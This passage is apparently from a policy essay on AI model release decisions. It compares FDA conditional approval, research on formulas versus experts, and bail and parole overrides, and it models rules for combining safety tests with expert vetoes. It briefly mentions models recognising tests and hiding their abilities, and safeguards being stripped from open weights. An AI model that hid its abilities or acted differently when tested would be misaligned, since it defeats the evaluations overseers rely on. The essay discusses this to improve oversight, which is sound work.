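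The FDA has also been consulting its committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% to 6%, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication.

In autumn 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop holding advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. The FDA was still holding them in mid-2026, when one committee voted on treatments for Duchenne and melanoma (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). That July, another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting. Outside advisers are therefore not always the more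 cautious side, and their votes deserve less weight if they have a stake in the result.

The commissioner has the final say on an appeal like Unger's. In December 2026 the FDA again had an acting commissioner, and some analysts expected no permanent one before the end of the president's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

### Whether the conditions worked

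When the FDA approved eteplirsen, it required Sarepta to run a controlled trial of whether the drug improved boys' movement. RAPS (2016) reported that at the April 2016 committee meeting it was unclear whether the company would ever run a placebo-controlled trial once the drug was on sale. Unger wrote that the FDA had never managed to take a drug off the market over a company's failure to confirm its benefit, and predicted that eteplirsen would stay on sale whatever happened.

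In late 2019 an FDA official criticised Sarepta for not conducting the trial on time, in a decision that granted the company's appeal over golodirsen, a similar drug that relied on the same surrogate (Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*). Unger had opposed that approval as well. The agency thus approved a second Sarepta drug while the trial required for the first was overdue.

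Woodcock had also expected a planned trial of related drugs to show whether dystrophin was a good surrogate. In November 2025, nine years after the eteplirsen approval, Sarepta announced that golodirsen and another of these drugs had not produced a statistically significant benefit on the main measure in its trial.

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy* (October 2026) profiled an eteplirsen patient who was doing better than expected. One such case is encouraging, but the disease progresses at different speeds in different people, which is why the FDA wanted a controlled trial.

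The FDA does sometimes seek to withdraw an approval that its advisers want to keep. Daval and colleagues found eight committee votes on whether to withdraw an accelerated approval. In two of them, the advisers voted to keep a use of the cancer drug atezolizumab, and the FDA asked for its withdrawal anyway. Withdrawing a use is probably easier when the drug has other approved uses and patients have other treatments. Families with no other treatment will fight much harder to keep a drug.

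A company also has little reason to hurry a trial that could lead to the withdrawal of a drug it already sells. In December 2022 Congress addressed this by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. Congress also made it easier to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out diligently.

### Conditions on a model that nobody can recall

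Conditional approval makes sense only if the regulator can reverse it. The FDA can stop the supply of a drug, and patients will eventually run out. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Nobody can withdraw an AI model once its weights are public, because anyone with a copy can keep running it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A study after release might still show that the model was dangerous, and defenders could use the warning. If a model's weights were stolen, nobody could withdraw it either, even if its developer had never meant to publish it.

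For an open-weight model, the confirmatory work therefore has to come before publication. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, while outside testers looked for specified harms and tried to remove the safeguards by retraining a secure copy. It would publish the weights only if the results met criteria fixed before testing began. The delay would hold back legitimate research and use, a harm Woodcock wanted regulators to take seriously. But a developer that wrongly withheld the weights could still release them later, while it could not undo a mistaken release.

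A hosted model could go on sale while tests continued, but the eteplirsen case suggests giving the permission an expiry date. Sales would then stop if the developer didn't deliver the promised results on time. The FDA instead let Sarepta keep selling eteplirsen while the trial was late, and the agency could stop sales only by starting a dispute with the company.

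## Experiments on rules against experts, and ways to combine the two

Ellis Unger and Janet Woodcock disagreed about one drug, which cannot show whether officials who overrule a standard are usually right. Psychologists and economists have studied that question in fields such as psychiatric diagnosis and bail, where they can compare predictions with outcomes across thousands of similar decisions.

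### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the people were clinical psychologists, and they were predicting outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), note that the formulas did better in almost every study, although they used only some of the information the psychologists had.

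Later research mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas won in 63 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The review excluded weather forecasts and other predictions that weren't about people, so it provides little direct evidence about judging a new AI model.

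Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, then used those weights as a formula for new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They used only the clinicians' own knowledge, but applied it the same way every time.

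### People who override a risk score

The people who decide whether to release an AI model usually see test results and can override them. Criminal justice is a closer comparison than psychology because officers and judges often see a risk score they can override.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States after a conviction. A scoring tool used 15 factors to assign each person one of four risk levels. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards. The study measured accuracy using AUC, which here is roughly the chance that a person who went on to reoffend had a higher risk level than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

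| Reason for the override | Share of all people supervised | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offenders | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies, such as on severe mental illness | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's own discretion | 5.1% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 10.6% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the policy on sex offenders. Officers who used it moved 93% of the offenders it covered to the highest level, which made the levels almost useless for telling them apart. The policy was more like a second, cruder rule than an expert's judgement of each person. Accuracy also fell when officers changed levels at their own discretion, but by much less. Their most common reason was drug or alcohol abuse, which the tool had already counted.

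These figures may be unfair to the officers, because if closer supervision prevents crime, a correct decision to move someone up a level will look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rate of new arrests was 15% under both the original and the revised levels. But that rate could not have changed, since both sets of levels cover the same people.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose risk scores were close to the boundary between two supervision levels. Within three years, 55% of those whom officers moved up a level were arrested again, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the score. The study used the random assignment of parolees to officers to estimate the effect of these overrides, and concluded that moving parolees up reduced reoffending and moving them down made no significant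 difference. This is good evidence that stricter supervision helped, but not that officers predicted reoffending better than the tool did.

Anyone grading AI experts would have the same problem. If an expert's warning leads a company to add safeguards and nothing goes wrong, it is unclear whether the safeguards worked or the warning was mistaken.

The broader evidence on overrides is still unfavourable. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools. In studies that analysed the overridden cases separately, AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.593.

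*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges would not look worse for releasing more people. On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points. The algorithm did better than 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

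The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but they made better use of facts the algorithm did not have, such as a defendant's mental health and finances. The weaker judges overreacted to vivid events. After a defendant on release was accused of serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

Some experts therefore know things that a good rule leaves out, but a company could not identify these experts by seniority. Angelova and colleagues could identify the better judges only because each had decided many cases with known results, and no AI expert has a comparable record of release decisions.

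### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in human judgement, and Gary Klein studied skilled firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree about intuition but agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

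An experienced fire commander can often sense that a building is about to collapse, because there are usually warning signs and the commander has seen many fires. Experts on world politics have no such advantage when they make long-term forecasts, and in one large study they did no better than newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide, since a baseless intuition can feel as convincing as a skilled one.

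Release decisions for new AI models meet neither condition well. Each model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, and the cues change in meaning. For example, a good score on a behaviour test became less reassuring once models began to recognise tests. Feedback is slow because serious harm is rare and may take months to appear, by which time the company has often released another model. If the company withholds a model, it gets no feedback at all. Anthropic's staff faced a similar problem in the Opus 4.6 survey, since none of them had ever seen a model replace a researcher.

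Forecasts of catastrophe are especially hard to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at a yearly risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore hardly show which estimate was better, even though one is five times the other.

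The same person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with accounts but much less skilled at spotting fraud. Someone who searches for ways past a model's filters finds out within minutes whether an idea worked, and can try hundreds. OpenAI's hands-on testers also had fairly good conditions for learning in 2025, because updates were frequent and users complained within days. Their judgements on these tasks deserve more trust than an overall estimate of catastrophic risk, even one from the same people.

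### Why good rules are missing too

A reliable formula needs many similar past cases, a measurable outcome, the right list of factors, and conditions that will not soon make it obsolete. AI developers have plenty of test scores but very few measured harms to compare them with, so Meehl's findings do not show that they should simply follow their thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes linking test results to real-world harm as still difficult, partly because real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure.

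Companies have therefore set most thresholds by judgement, as Anthropic did with its 0.6 limit for automated research. Such a threshold is an expert opinion written down in advance. Writing it down has some value, since Goldberg's formulas were also based only on experts' opinions and still beat the experts by being consistent. But Goldberg applied them to hundreds of patients who had all taken the same test, whereas a threshold for AI may apply to only a few models before it needs replacing.

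One experiment produced a result that can be used to check both safety tests and expert judgement. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The difference was not statistically significant.

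The tests had suggested that AI would help much more. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. Experts had also expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. Virologists were furthest from the actual result, at 40%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, predicted 16%. The samples were small, so this ranking is tentative, but expertise in virology clearly did not guarantee a good forecast.

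So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models used are also well over a year old. The result is more useful as evidence about forecasting than about whether AI helps, because the tests and most of the experts were wrong in the same direction.

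Experts can underestimate AI as well as overestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters badly underestimated the year's gains on Cybench, a hacking test, but slightly overestimated gains on a software test.

More trials would give experts the feedback they lack and show which test scores predict real harm. But in a commentary on the laboratory trial, METR (2026) notes that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four leading models came out during the trial. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. It says this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a release.

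### Four ways to combine tests and experts

Until there is better evidence, a company has to decide what to do when tests and experts, both imperfect, disagree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 out of 100 models are dangerous. Tests flag 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Experts flag 60% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Assume for now that the tests' errors and the experts' errors are independent, so that experts are no more likely to miss a dangerous model when the tests have missed it too.

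| Decision rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tests govern | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Experts govern | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Either can block | 0.6 | 26.6 |
| Both must agree to block | 2.9 | 1.9 |

If either can block a release, a dangerous model is released only when both miss it. The chance of that is 12% (30% × 40%), or on average 0.6 of the five dangerous models. A safe model is released only when neither flags it, which has a 72% chance (90% × 80%), so the company blocks 28% of the 95 safe models. Aviation law works this way, since an aircraft must both meet the standards and have no unsafe feature. A company uses the last rule in the table if it lets experts clear a model that has failed its tests.

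With these numbers, experts alone let through more dangerous models and block more safe ones than tests alone, but they could still be useful as a second check. Adding an expert veto to the tests prevents 0.9 dangerous releases (1.5 − 0.6) but blocks 17.1 more safe models (26.6 − 9.5). The veto is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous release is more than 19 times as bad as needlessly blocking a safe model (17.1 ÷ 0.9).

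Letting experts clear a failed model has the opposite effect, avoiding 7.6 needless blocks but allowing 1.4 more dangerous releases. This is worthwhile only if a dangerous release is less than about 5.4 times as bad as a needless block. If it is between 5.4 and 19 times as bad, the company does best to follow the tests.

The right rule therefore depends on the hazard. Releasing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people is surely more than 19 times as bad as delaying a safe one, so experts should be able to block the release. For a fault such as an irritating tone, the ratio of those harms may be much lower, and an expert veto could do more harm than good.

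### Why experts should judge before they see the scores

The laboratory trial suggests that assuming independent errors overstates the veto's benefit. Suppose instead that experts miss 80% of the dangerous models that the tests miss. They still catch three of the five dangerous models overall, but the tests have already caught 2.7 of these. The veto now prevents only 0.3 dangerous releases. If it still blocks 17.1 more safe models, a dangerous release has to be more than 57 times as bad as a needless block for the veto to be worthwhile (17.1 ÷ 0.3).

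Experts who resemble the tests might also repeat some of their false alarms, so the veto would block fewer safe models. But even if the experts flagged every safe model that the tests flagged, the figure would be about 32, still well above 19.

Showing experts the scores first can easily create this overlap, because people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, people estimate a much higher average price for a German car after a question that mentions $100,000 than after one that mentions $30,000, and then confidently deny that the number affected them.

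Recommendations can also change what professionals decide. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions of risk did not. Albright argues that a recommendation changes what a judge stands to lose from a decision, presumably because the judge can point to it if something goes wrong. A passing test score could similarly protect an AI expert from blame.

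Experts should therefore use the model, study how its developer trained it, and write down their view of the risk before they see the scores. They can then look at the scores, which may contain information that ought to change their minds, and revise that view in writing, with reasons. Keeping both versions lets a reader see whether the scores changed an expert's view.

This will not make experts fully independent of the tests. If a model hides its abilities, both the test results and the impressions of people using it could be wrong, and experts who designed the tests will probably overlook the same problems the tests miss. It would help to include some experts who had no part in the testing and who rely on other evidence, such as the model's internal workings or records of past incidents.

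### Pressure, partial release and better tests

The example also assumes that experts flag models at the same rate whatever the consequences for their employer, but a company committed to a launch may gradually discourage doubts. If pressure stopped the experts from flagging anything, only the tests could block a model under the "either can block" rule, and 1.5 of the five dangerous models would be released, compared with all five under the "both must agree" rule. Giving experts the power to clear a model that failed the tests is therefore much riskier than giving them the power to stop one that passed.

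Outside pressure does not necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little. Klein's "premortem" is one way to draw out doubts inside an organisation. Members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons in turn. This makes it normal to raise a problem before a launch, though someone still has to act on it.

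Another simplification is that the company either releases a model or blocks it. A company can instead limit who uses a doubtful model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Suppose that needlessly restricting a model is a tenth as bad as needlessly blocking it, and that a restriction prevents half the harm from a dangerous model. If the experts' veto only restricted a model, it would be worthwhile once a dangerous release was 3.8 times as bad as a needless block, instead of 19 times. Experts could then act on weaker suspicions. A company cannot restrict access to a model whose weights are public.

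Experts can also improve the tests, which may help more than any single veto. If their warnings led to new tests that caught 80% of dangerous models instead of 70%, without blocking any more safe models, the tests alone would let through an average of 1 dangerous model in the next hundred instead of 1.5.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then used those signs to train new nurses. An AI company could follow this precedent by questioning a tester who finds a model "slightly off" about particular cases, then turning the answers into a test.
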